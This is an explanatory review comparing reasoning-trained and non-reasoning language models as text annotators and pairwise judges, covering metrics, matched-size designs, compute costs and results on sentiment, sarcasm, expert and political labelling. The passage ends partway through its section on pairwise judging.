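# Are reasoning-trained language models more reliable annotators than non-reasoning models of similar size?

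## What is being compared, and what makes an annotator reliable?

Annotation means attaching labels to items, such as deciding whether a post is hateful, which emotion a comment expresses, or whether a chatbot's reply is safe. People once did nearly all of it, working from a written guideline, but researchers and companies now give much of it to large language models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested models on 18 annotation tasks and note that a growing share of empirical social science relies on labels produced by models. An annotator is any person or model that assigns labels or scores. A judge is an annotator that scores or compares answers written by models.

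Suppose an annotator must decide whether the post "People like that shouldn't be allowed to live here" is hateful. An ordinary language model can give "yes" or "no" as its first word. Before giving a label, a reasoning-trained model writes a passage called a trace, which might consider who "people like that" are, whether the post quotes someone else, and what the annotation guideline says about calls for exclusion. Users can also get an ordinary model to write a trace by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. This prompting does not change the model itself, so studies of it provide only indirect evidence about the effects of reasoning training. One such study is *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which compares seven reasoning strategies on ten models.

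### How a model learns to reason before it answers

The best-documented way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the method in detail. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the prescribed tags. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 reach the right answer, those four become more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. No rule governs what the reasoning contains. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,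 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew steadily longer although the reward did not favor length.

Hatefulness has no such checker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that makers of open models typically train reasoning on verifiable problems and do not explicitly train judging. DeepSeek's released model went through a further stage of training, but general instructions and rewards based on human preferences were included only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. Whether skill at math carries over to labeling therefore has to be measured, and the answer depends on how one defines a reliable annotator.

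### Four meanings of "reliable"

Most studies define reliability as agreement with a reference label, which comes from an expert or from the majority of several people. This measure is only as sound as the reference. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, argue that when people disagree about hate speech or emotion, the cause is often real ambiguity or a difference in values. If three out of five annotators call a post hateful, a model that answers "not hateful" is scored as wrong, even though two annotators gave the same answer.

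Consistency is separate from correctness. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second run can change a label. When a model judges which of two answers is better, its verdict can also depend on their order, which is why Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, presented every pair in both orders. A judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdict on every rerun but change it whenever the order is swapped. Repeatable labels are also not necessarily correct. When Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, had a model sort 150 texts twice, it gave the same label 99% of the time but agreed with one human rater on only 84% of texts and with another on 85%.

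Some jobs need a usable score as well as a label, so that a user can send doubtful items to a person or move the decision threshold, the score above which an item receives the positive label. The obvious choice is the token score, the probability that the model gives to the label word, but it is often unavailable. Ibrahim and Zaki reached 19 language models through interfaces that returned no usable token probabilities, so they asked the models to state their confidence as a number. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, instructs them to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, so users of the models it covers lose the token score when they switch reasoning on.

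The remaining property is balance. An annotator that flags too much can make as many mistakes as one that flags too little, but the direction of the mistakes matters a great deal for moderation and for estimating how common hate speech is.

### The measures, on one worked example

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 posts and found 100 hateful, and an invented Model A labels the same posts.

| | Experts: hateful | Experts: not hateful | Total |
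|---|---|---|---|
| Model A flags | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Model A passes | 20 | 840 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that match, here 920 in 1,000, or 92%. Recall is the share of truly hateful posts that the model catches, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 60 in 900, or 6.7%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 80 in 140, or 57%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67 for the hateful class and 0.95 for the harmless one. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.81, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

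Much of that 92% agreement would be expected by chance. Two annotators who flagged posts at random, one at the model's rate of 14% and the other at the experts' rate of 10%, would agree on 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.90 = 78.8% of posts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, here (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.62. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, the two human raters in Ariel and colleagues' check, who chose among three labels, agreed on 82% of texts, a kappa of 0.67.

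Now add Model B, which flags only 40 posts, 30 of them correctly, and a lazy annotator that never flags anything.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 80% | 6.7% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 92% | 30% | 1.1% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Never flags | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 | 0 |

A and B have the same accuracy, only two points above the lazy annotator's, but they make different kinds of errors. Three quarters of A's errors are false alarms, while seven eighths of B's are misses. If the models supply scores, a tester can compare them at the same false positive rate. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of hateful posts caught when the threshold allows at most nine false alarms among the 900 harmless posts.

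Macro-F1 also needs a baseline. In Ibrahim and Zaki's set of tasks, random guessing scores about 3 out of 100 on identifying dialect features, which has many classes, and 50 on detecting misinformation, which has two. A score of 40 would be much better than guessing on the dialect task but worse than guessing on the misinformation task.

### Three ways to match models for size

The closest match compares one model with itself, using a thinking switch that makes it answer with or without a trace. Jayarao and colleagues did this with the 0.6-, 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues did it with versions of up to 8 billion. "Size" here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The two modes have the same size and training data but differ in output length and compute, and sometimes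 in their settings for randomness. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, followed Qwen's recommended settings, which differ between the modes.

The larger difficulty is that turning thinking off does not undo a model's reasoning training. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three models from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one on reasoning traces, one on direct answers and one on a mixture. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the direct-answer model scored 53% with answers that averaged 430 tokens (word pieces). The mixed model, with thinking switched off, scored 77% and averaged 2,971 tokens. Comparing a model with thinking on and off therefore measures what a trace adds to a model that has already learned from traces. On mathematics, at least, that probably understates the difference between a reasoning-trained model and an ordinary one.

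Comparing a distilled model with its non-reasoning twin comes closer to the contrast that interests most users. The distilled model has learned from the traces of a larger reasoning model, and the twin is the ordinary model of the same size and family. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) paired DeepSeek's distilled models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with Llama and Qwen2.5 models in this way, and also ran switch comparisons. Ni and colleagues used the same distilled series. The twin's maker tuned it on human preferences, while the distilled model was trained on traces, so if the distilled model annotates worse, the cause may be the reasoning or the loss of whatever the extra training displaced. The choice of twin also matters. Ni and colleagues left out the 7-billion-parameter distilled model because its base is a Qwen model specialised for mathematics, which is a poor starting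 point for annotating hate speech.

Comparisons between different makers' models are the least controlled, because training data, tuning and default settings all vary, and the size of many commercial models is secret. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Google models at low reasoning effort and one Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, with reasoning off. Their results can help a buyer choose a model, but they cannot show that reasoning caused a difference. Little other evidence is available for the newest flagship models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, users cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, but they can on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the highest effort levels. OpenAI likewise offers no "none" setting on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but offers one on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. This is one reason why so much of the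 matched evidence comes from open models from 2024 and 2025.

In all three designs, a program has to extract the label from the model's text, and when extraction fails, the item usually counts as an error regardless of the model's judgement. On Ibrahim and Zaki's first pass, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 returned many empty answers because their reasoning had used up the token allowance. Ibrahim and Zaki then switched reasoning off for Kimi and turned it down for GLM. Extraction can also fail when the model does answer. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, one large Qwen model was asked for a bare final answer in a box but usually left out the box (in 31,129 of 38,251 replies on one benchmark). A strict scorer would have marked all of these replies wrong. If a study does not report its share of unreadable answers, a gap of a few points may be due to formatting. Decision models, a new class of annotator,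 avoid the problem by scoring a fixed list of labels in a single pass without writing any text.

### Equal size is not equal compute

Two models of 8 billion parameters need about the same computation per token, but the one that writes a reasoning trace produces many more tokens. The size of the increase depends on whether one measures computation, time or price. Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and found that thinking multiplied them by only 1.3 to 4.3. The ratio is modest largely because a judging prompt contains a question and two complete answers, which the model must process with or without thinking. Huang and Wang timed their models on sentiment labelling and found ratios from about 1 to 54, the highest for Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, on a task with 27 emotions. Models process a prompt in parallel but write one token after another, so thinking increases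 running time more than it increases the operation count. Huang and Wang also asked every model for a brief explanation with its label, which lengthened the answers given without reasoning and, if anything, narrowed the ratio. Commercial providers charge by the token, and Anthropic bills thinking as output even when the user never receives the text.

One can also ask how well the ordinary model would do with the same amount of compute. Jayarao and colleagues tried several ways of using extra compute on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, putting seven worked examples in the prompt used 8.2 times the baseline compute and added 4.5 points of accuracy. Combining repeated runs used three times the baseline compute and added less than one point. Thinking used 1.8 times the baseline compute and added 10.5 points.

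Using a bigger model seems to be a better use of compute than turning on thinking. Averaged over the benchmark's four categories, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 77.9% with thinking on, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% with thinking off. The larger model uses roughly 2.4 times as much compute per token, while thinking multiplies the smaller model's compute by about 1.8. This is a rough calculation on one model family, but it suggests that a clear advantage at equal size can nearly disappear when compute is closer to equal.

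### Ordinary models often reason unasked

Every one of these designs assumes that the "direct" answer contains no reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026. They examined 20 published comparisons of prompting strategies with a baseline and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from working through the problem in its visible answer. They then ran 29 open models on three benchmarks of mathematics, logic and language under three conditions: the model reasoned step by step, the prompt asked for only the final answer, or the researchers forced a direct answer by writing its opening themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens.

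When told not to show their work, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of questions in each of the two mathematics sets and on 32% in the set of logic and language tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These rates overstate how often the models reasoned, because some long answers only restated the question. Depending on the benchmark, 44% to 68% of long answers contained a reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of short answers.

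The choice of baseline had a large effect on measured gains. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting improved the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had answered 79% of the requests at length, so the requested-answer baseline already included much of the benefit. Across the 29 models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. The problem extends to thinking switches. Among eight models that have one, changing the baseline reversed 11 of 28 pairs on grade-school mathematics.

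Forcing the answer does not fully solve the problem, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how the model behaves. The study also contains no annotation tasks, and there is good reason to expect less leakage in simple labelling. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined six models with thinking turned off or set to its minimum and found explicit reasoning in about 5% of answers to yes/no questions, 46% of multiple-choice answers and nearly 100% of open-ended ones. The rate also varied by subject. On four-option questions, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 4% of its answers in the humanities and 60% in science and mathematics.

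Labelling text as hateful or not is therefore likely to give a fairly clean contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The contrast may be less clean when a judge compares two solutions to a mathematics problem, even though that task also has only two options. A small measured gain from reasoning on that task could mean that the non-reasoning judge was already reasoning. Ariel and colleagues recommend reporting the lengths of the direct answers, which give a first indication of whether it was.

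## Does reasoning make models more accurate at sorting texts into categories?

Huang and Wang studied this question using sentiment analysis, which means labelling texts by the feeling they express. They ran each of seven open models from 2025 with thinking on and with thinking off. The models came from IBM's Granite series, Alibaba's Qwen3 series and Mistral's Magistral. The texts were IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), Amazon product reviews (five grades, from strongly negative to strongly positive) and social media comments from GoEmotions (27 emotions). Each prompt contained between 0 and 50 worked examples.

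The table gives F1 scores for prompts without worked examples, first with thinking off and then with thinking on. The scores for products and emotions are weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their frequency, unlike macro-F1.

| Model | Film reviews (2 classes) | Product reviews (5 classes) | Emotions (27 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | 95.3 → 95.4 | 74.1 → 63.9 | 32.2 → 26.1 |
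| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 → 97.5 | 75.9 → 69.9 | 37.5 → 38.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 96.6 → 95.7 | 79.8 → 77.3 | 28.9 → 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.2 → 97.7 | 71.1 → 77.9 | 35.8 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.5 → 98.2 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 36.1 → 42.6 |
| Magistral 24B | 94.8 → 96.9 | 66.1 → 78.3 | 22.0 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.2 → 98.6 | 75.7 → 74.9 | 34.7 → 41.6 |
| Running time, on ÷ off | 2.5 to 12.2 | 1.8 to 20.0 | 5.3 to 25.7 |

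Thinking improved emotion classification for six of the seven models, and the average change was a gain of 4.3 points. Magistral gained 16.0 points, while Granite 2B, the smallest model, lost 6.1. On product reviews, three models improved and four got worse, with an average change of half a point. On film reviews, no score changed by more than 2.1 points.

Much of Magistral's large gain comes from its low starting score. With thinking off, it had the lowest emotion score of the seven models, and with thinking on, it roughly matched Qwen3-4B, a model one sixth of its size. Adding worked examples with thinking off raised its score from 22.0 to 35.0. When each mode had its best number of examples, thinking still scored 8.8 points higher but took 54 times as long.

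Product reviews show a similar pattern. The three models that scored below 72 with thinking off all improved with thinking on, and the four that scored above 74 all got worse. Part of this could be chance, because a score that is low by bad luck tends to rise on any second measurement. But the results with worked examples fit the same pattern. With thinking off, the examples raised six of the seven models to between 81 and 89. Turning thinking on then raised no model's score by more than half a point, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's by 6.8. The line between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a convention of the dataset, so models may learn it better from a few examples than by reasoning at length.

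### Does the number of classes matter?

Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning helps more as the number of classes grows. The steady trend they cite comes from pooling comparisons of the same model with thinking switched on and off with comparisons of separate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. That pair produced the 19.9-point loss on two-class sentiment that they highlight in their abstract. The on-off comparisons alone show no steady trend. Thinking failed to help in 36% of them with two classes, 57% with five and 14% with 27, counting both the runs without examples and the runs with the best number of examples.

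These three datasets can't show whether the number of labels affects how much thinking helps, because they also differ in subject (films, products and everyday conversation) and in how much room they leave for improvement. With thinking off, the seven models averaged 96.7 on film reviews, so thinking could have added at most 3.3 points, but they averaged only 32.5 on emotions. A cleaner experiment would keep the same comments and merge the 27 emotions into a few broad groups, then into two.

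*TextReasoningBench* is a useful check because its hardest tasks have only two classes. It reports results for nine models (its abstract counts ten) on five datasets, with five runs of every combination. The models sort news items into four topics (AG News), questions into six types by the answer they call for (TREC), and sentences from film reviews into positive and negative (SST-2). The other two datasets consist of tweets, which the models label as ironic or not in one and as sarcastic or not in the other. The seven strategies include a direct answer, a short step-by-step trace, a vote among several traces, a tree-shaped search through possible lines of reasoning, and "long" reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens. Of the six models with results for long reasoning, only Qwen3-8B is small. It is also the only small model in the study with a thinking mode.

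The next table shows how many points of macro-F1 each model gained or lost when it moved from direct answers to long reasoning.

| Model | Topics (4) | Question types (6) | Film sentiment (2) | Irony (2) | Sarcasm (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | +1.7 | −0.4 | +28.9 | +28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +4.9 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +6.7 | +10.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +8.5 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.3 | −1.6 | +0.7 | −3.5 | −0.8 |
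| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.9 | +4.4 |

Long reasoning raised the score in 19 of the 30 cases. All the gains above five points came on two-class tasks, while no score on the six question types changed by more than 2.4 points. The number of classes is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

Room for improvement fits the results better than subjectivity does. *TextReasoningBench* attributes the pattern to subjectivity, since irony and sarcasm depend on what a writer meant. But it also classes film sentiment as subjective, and reasoning made less than a point of difference there, where all six models already scored at least 92.9. On sarcasm, the three models with the weakest direct scores (32.0, 53.7 and 56.4) gained between 10 and 28 points, while the other three changed by between −0.8 and +4.4. GPT-5.2 is a partial exception,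 since it had the best direct score and still gained 4.4.

The increase in token use varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 used 3.7 times as many tokens with long reasoning as with direct answers, and its average score over the five datasets rose from 87.3 to 88.9. Qwen3-8B used about 3.9 times as many, estimated from the published efficiency scores, and its average rose from 65.8 to 78.3. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 13 times as many and Kimi-K2 more than 50 times as many. Both also gained on irony and sarcasm. With tree search, Qwen3-8B used about 30 times as many tokens as with direct answers. It got its best sarcasm score, 67.7, but its score on question types fell from 81.8 to 54.1.

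The same efficiency scores raise a doubt about the baseline. They imply that Qwen3-8B used about 28 tokens per tweet for its "direct" sarcasm labels, but about 170 per tweet for irony and 180 per sentence for film sentiment, where long reasoning used about 280. The model was probably explaining its answers without being asked to, as Ariel and colleagues found in mathematics. If so, the near-tie on film sentiment partly compares a shorter explanation with a longer one.

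Worked examples sometimes helped more than reasoning. Four examples without reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on news topics from 78.3 to 86.0, compared with 82.3 for long reasoning without examples. On sarcasm, however, the model scored only 42.3 with four examples and no reasoning, compared with 60.4 with long reasoning.

### What changed in the sarcasm labels

Qwen3-8B's direct answers matched only 32% of the sarcasm labels. Random guessing would match about half, so a score this low means the model assigned one label much more often than the other, and that label was wrong for most tweets.

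We can estimate what went wrong from the published scores, because with two classes, accuracy and macro-F1 together largely determine how many labels of each kind were correct. The scores on this dataset fit a test set of about 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 others. The rates below are approximate because they assume that split and that every answer was readable. They include Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model that did worse on sarcasm when prompted to think step by step.

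| Model and method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Sarcastic tweets caught | Other tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 32% | 32.0 | nearly all | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 68% | 60.4 | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 78% | 62.1 | 48% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step by step | 56% | 52.2 | 96% | 51% |

When answering without reasoning, Qwen3-8B labelled about four in five non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic. Long reasoning cut these false positives by more than half, but the model then missed about one in six sarcastic tweets. A stricter threshold for calling a tweet sarcastic could produce the same change without any improvement in the underlying judgement. The 28-point gain is useful to anyone labelling similar data, but it does not prove that reasoning made the model better at telling sarcasm from sincerity.

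Llama moved in the opposite direction. When it reasoned step by step, it correctly identified twice as many sarcastic tweets as when it answered directly, but it also mislabeled almost three times as many ordinary tweets as sarcastic. Its accuracy fell by 21 points because ordinary tweets are six times as common in this test set. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same rates would give 73% accuracy with reasoning and 65% without it. Llama's macro-F1 on irony also fell with reasoning, from 70.2 to 62.0, but the published scores are not enough to determine whether the cause is the same.

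*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that every model it tested had a lower F1 at flagging malicious prompts with thinking on. All the models used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the result doesn't show whether thinking worsened their judgement or shifted their scores. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar case with images instead of text. On one yes/no task, thinking lowered accuracy by 2.9 points but raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.43, which the paper interprets as a shift in the decision rather than better classification.

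### Specialist and political texts

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on specialist texts that experts had labelled under written guidelines, using 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. It compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini, with four non-reasoning models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its middle column gives the highest direct-answer score among the four non-reasoning models on each dataset.

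| Task (number of labels) | Best ordinary model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between people, firms and sums of money (22) | 67.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Stance of monetary policy statements (3) | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Type of contract clause (32) | 86.5 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Function of a passage in a legal decision (7) | 47.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Role of a passage in a biomedical abstract (5) | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.5 |

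None of these differences is statistically significant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did significantly better on two datasets, the financial relations and the biomedical abstracts, but only against ordinary models that had reasoned step by step. Those models usually did worse than ordinary models that answered directly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models offer little advantage for expert annotation.

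That conclusion is too strong for the data. With 200 items, even the five-point lead on biomedical abstracts is not significant (p = 0.11), so the test could easily miss a difference that would matter in practice. The design also favors the ordinary models, because it picks the best of four for each dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ordinary model with the highest average, scored 68.7% over the five tasks, against 72.0% for o3-mini and 72.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But that gap of three or four points may be unrelated to reasoning, since the two reasoning models were newer than most of the others and the comparison does not match models for size.

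The same study's test of prompted reasoning is better controlled because it compares each ordinary model with itself. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average accuracy of each of the four ordinary models by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Sampling five traces and taking the majority label, which takes much more computation, improved on the direct answer by 0.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

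*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on four tasks involving political texts: rating speakers' approval of proposals in debates among EU finance ministers, judging how near or distant European Parliament speeches made climate change seem, labelling the tone of economic news, and assigning topics to speeches in New Zealand's parliament. Two reasoning-trained models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B, had the highest average F1. Two non-reasoning models more than twice their size, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, had the lowest. The top two came out in 2025 and the others in 2024, so general progress could explain the gap.

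The closest match in size is between Llama 3.1 70B and the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which is built on a Llama model. Of the six models, Llama did best on the approval task and DeepSeek did best on economic news, but DeepSeek used about 20 times as much energy. DeepSeek's results also depended heavily on the prompt. On the climate task, worked examples raised its F1 from about 0.39 to 0.68 and reduced the computing it needed, because it wrote less. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did slightly worse with examples. Because the differences are so large and erratic, McLaren and colleagues advise researchers to test candidate models on their own human-labelled sample instead of trusting published rankings.

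On some tasks, reasoning may have little room to improve measured agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students repeat the text classification from 14 published political science studies, all following the same written instructions. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students, and clearer instructions raised agreement both among people and between people and models. When models already agree with people as often as people agree with one another, better instructions may help more than longer reasoning.

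### Do models reason themselves out of correct labels?

Huang and Wang attribute the losses on simple tasks to over-deliberation. In the outputs they read, models classifying a clearly positive film review often listed small faults, such as a weak subplot, before giving a verdict, and this occasionally flipped the label. Judging whether a review is positive or negative usually requires only noticing the dominant tone. Weighing small cues is more useful for telling disappointment from sadness or annoyance from anger, which would explain why thinking helped models classify emotions.

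Over-deliberation is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Huang and Wang do not count how many correct labels reasoning made wrong or how many wrong ones it corrected. When they compared results on film reviews with thinking switched on and off, thinking did better in nine of 14 cases, so there was no general loss to explain. If over-deliberation is common, it mainly affects the distilled models and DeepSeek-R1, which did worse on film reviews than their non-reasoning counterparts.

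*TextReasoningBench* prints individual errors, and some of them suggest a different explanation. In one example, a model had to classify the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" by the type of answer it calls for. When answering directly, it chose "human", which matches the reference label. After step-by-step reasoning it chose "description", which is sensible because the person asking presumably wants to know what Lincoln did. In another example, a model that used tree search labeled a news item about wireless internet kiosks in the Indian state of Kerala "World", while the reference label is "Sci/Tech". In both cases the reasoning led the model to a defensible interpretation of the category names that differed from the dataset's convention.

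If unfamiliar conventions are the problem, worked examples should help most when the model reasons. The results for question types fit this prediction. Four examples raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 from 76.0 to 85.9 when it reasoned step by step, but lowered it from 81.8 to 78.3 when it answered directly. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and on news topics the examples improved direct answers more. The printed errors are also hand-picked, and several other printed cases show reasoning correcting a mistake. For example, the model first classified "What is the deepest lake in the US?" as "entity" and, after reasoning, correctly chose "location".

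McLaren and colleagues report the most dramatic apparent case of second-guessing. When they told DeepSeek-R1, which already writes a reasoning trace, to think step by step about economic news, its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.47. They suggest that the extra reasoning may have undermined correct initial judgements. But 0.47 is about what guessing would achieve on a two-class task, so second-guessing could explain the drop only if it happened on a very large scale. The instruction also made the model's answers much shorter, so a disrupted trace or a problem with the output format is at least as likely an explanation.

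Researchers could test the over-deliberation account directly by counting how many labels that were correct without reasoning become wrong with it, and how many wrong ones become right. Some labels change at random, so researchers would also need to count how many change when the model answers a second time without reasoning.

### Higher effort on newer models

Many newer models have several levels of reasoning effort instead of an on/off switch. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) compared low and high effort in five models from 2026 that classified faults in industrial machinery. The change in accuracy from low to high effort ranged from −1.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5. All five confidence intervals included zero, but with at most 72 cases per model, the test was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The interval for Opus 5.5 ran from −5.5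 to +17.1 points.

A larger test found clear gains for the strongest models. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) asked models to sort 1,500 astronomical alerts into five classes, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 points. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score did not change significantly, and the 4-billion-parameter version did clearly worse with thinking on. Small models do not always do worse, however. Granite 2B also lost accuracy on sentiment, but Qwen3-8B gained a lot on sarcasm. The alerts are also not plain text, and reasoning may help more with weighing several kinds of measurement than with judging the tone of a review.

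Closer to text labelling, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on expressions such as "this" or "here", whose meaning depends on the context. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on each class, was 15.6% with reasoning off and 94.2% at the highest effort. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored at least 30.7% at every setting. Because GPT-5.2 did worse than a smaller model with reasoning off, comparing its results with reasoning on and off may overstate how far a reasoning model would beat an ordinary model of its size. This makes all such comparisons harder to interpret, since in mathematics they probably understate what reasoning training adds.

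Low reasoning effort can be enough to get most of the available gain in accuracy. On the same task, Gemini 3 Pro reached 96.5% at low effort, for $0.003 per item, and did slightly worse at high effort. Raising GPT-5.2 from high to the highest effort improved its accuracy, but cost more per percentage point gained than any other increase in effort that improved accuracy in the study. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found similarly shrinking returns on general benchmarks. Raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to the highest level increased its score by 1.5 points on a test of academic knowledge and lowered it by half a point on a coding test.

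*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared effort levels task by task on four benchmarks of reasoning and agent work. Higher effort often raised overall accuracy, but models frequently failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On tasks solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a verified failure did at least as well as always using the highest.

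Annotators usually cannot copy that policy, because they get no signal when a label is wrong. Disagreement between models might provide one. Nakamura and colleagues propose using it to select difficult texts for human review, and annotators could also use it to choose which texts to label a second time at higher effort. It is uncertain whether this would improve the labels, since careful human readers also disagree about many of those texts.

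## Does reasoning make models better at judging which of two answers is better?

In pairwise judging, a model reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. This can take much more work than recognizing a topic or a tone. When two solutions to a mathematics problem reach different results, the model may have to solve the problem itself, or at least check the steps until it finds the mistake.

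In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a judge model compared two answers to a problem that depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The correct count is 8, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes a second factor. One answer missed the extra factor. With thinking off, the judge chose that answer because its explanations were more detailed. With thinking on, it redid the calculation and chose the other. Many pairs can be judged without this kind of calculation. The judge chose correctly in both modes when one answer attributed the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide.

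Judging code can also require solving the problem. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of programs, repairs and unit tests. In a typical pair, one program passes every test and the other fails at least one, but the judge cannot run either. General-purpose judges were prompted to write their own solution before comparing. Thinking models did best, and Qwen3-8B beat purpose-trained judges of up to 70 billion parameters. The larger purpose-trained judges build on a Llama model from 2024, so general progress since then may explain part of the gap.

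### The same judge with thinking on and off

Jayarao and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, testing three small Qwen3 models on the four categories of RewardBench. The hard chat category includes pairs in which the worse answer is eloquent or solves a slightly different task. The safety category tests whether the judge prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and helpful replies when they are harmless. The reasoning category covers mathematics and programming. Because every pair appears in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%.

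The table gives accuracy in percent, first with thinking off and then with thinking on.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 52.0 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

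Thinking raised scores by about ten points on average at every model size, but which categories improved most depended on the size. The smallest model gained 19 points on ordinary chat, where the largest had almost no room to improve. The 4B model gained 19 points on hard chat and 19 on reasoning.

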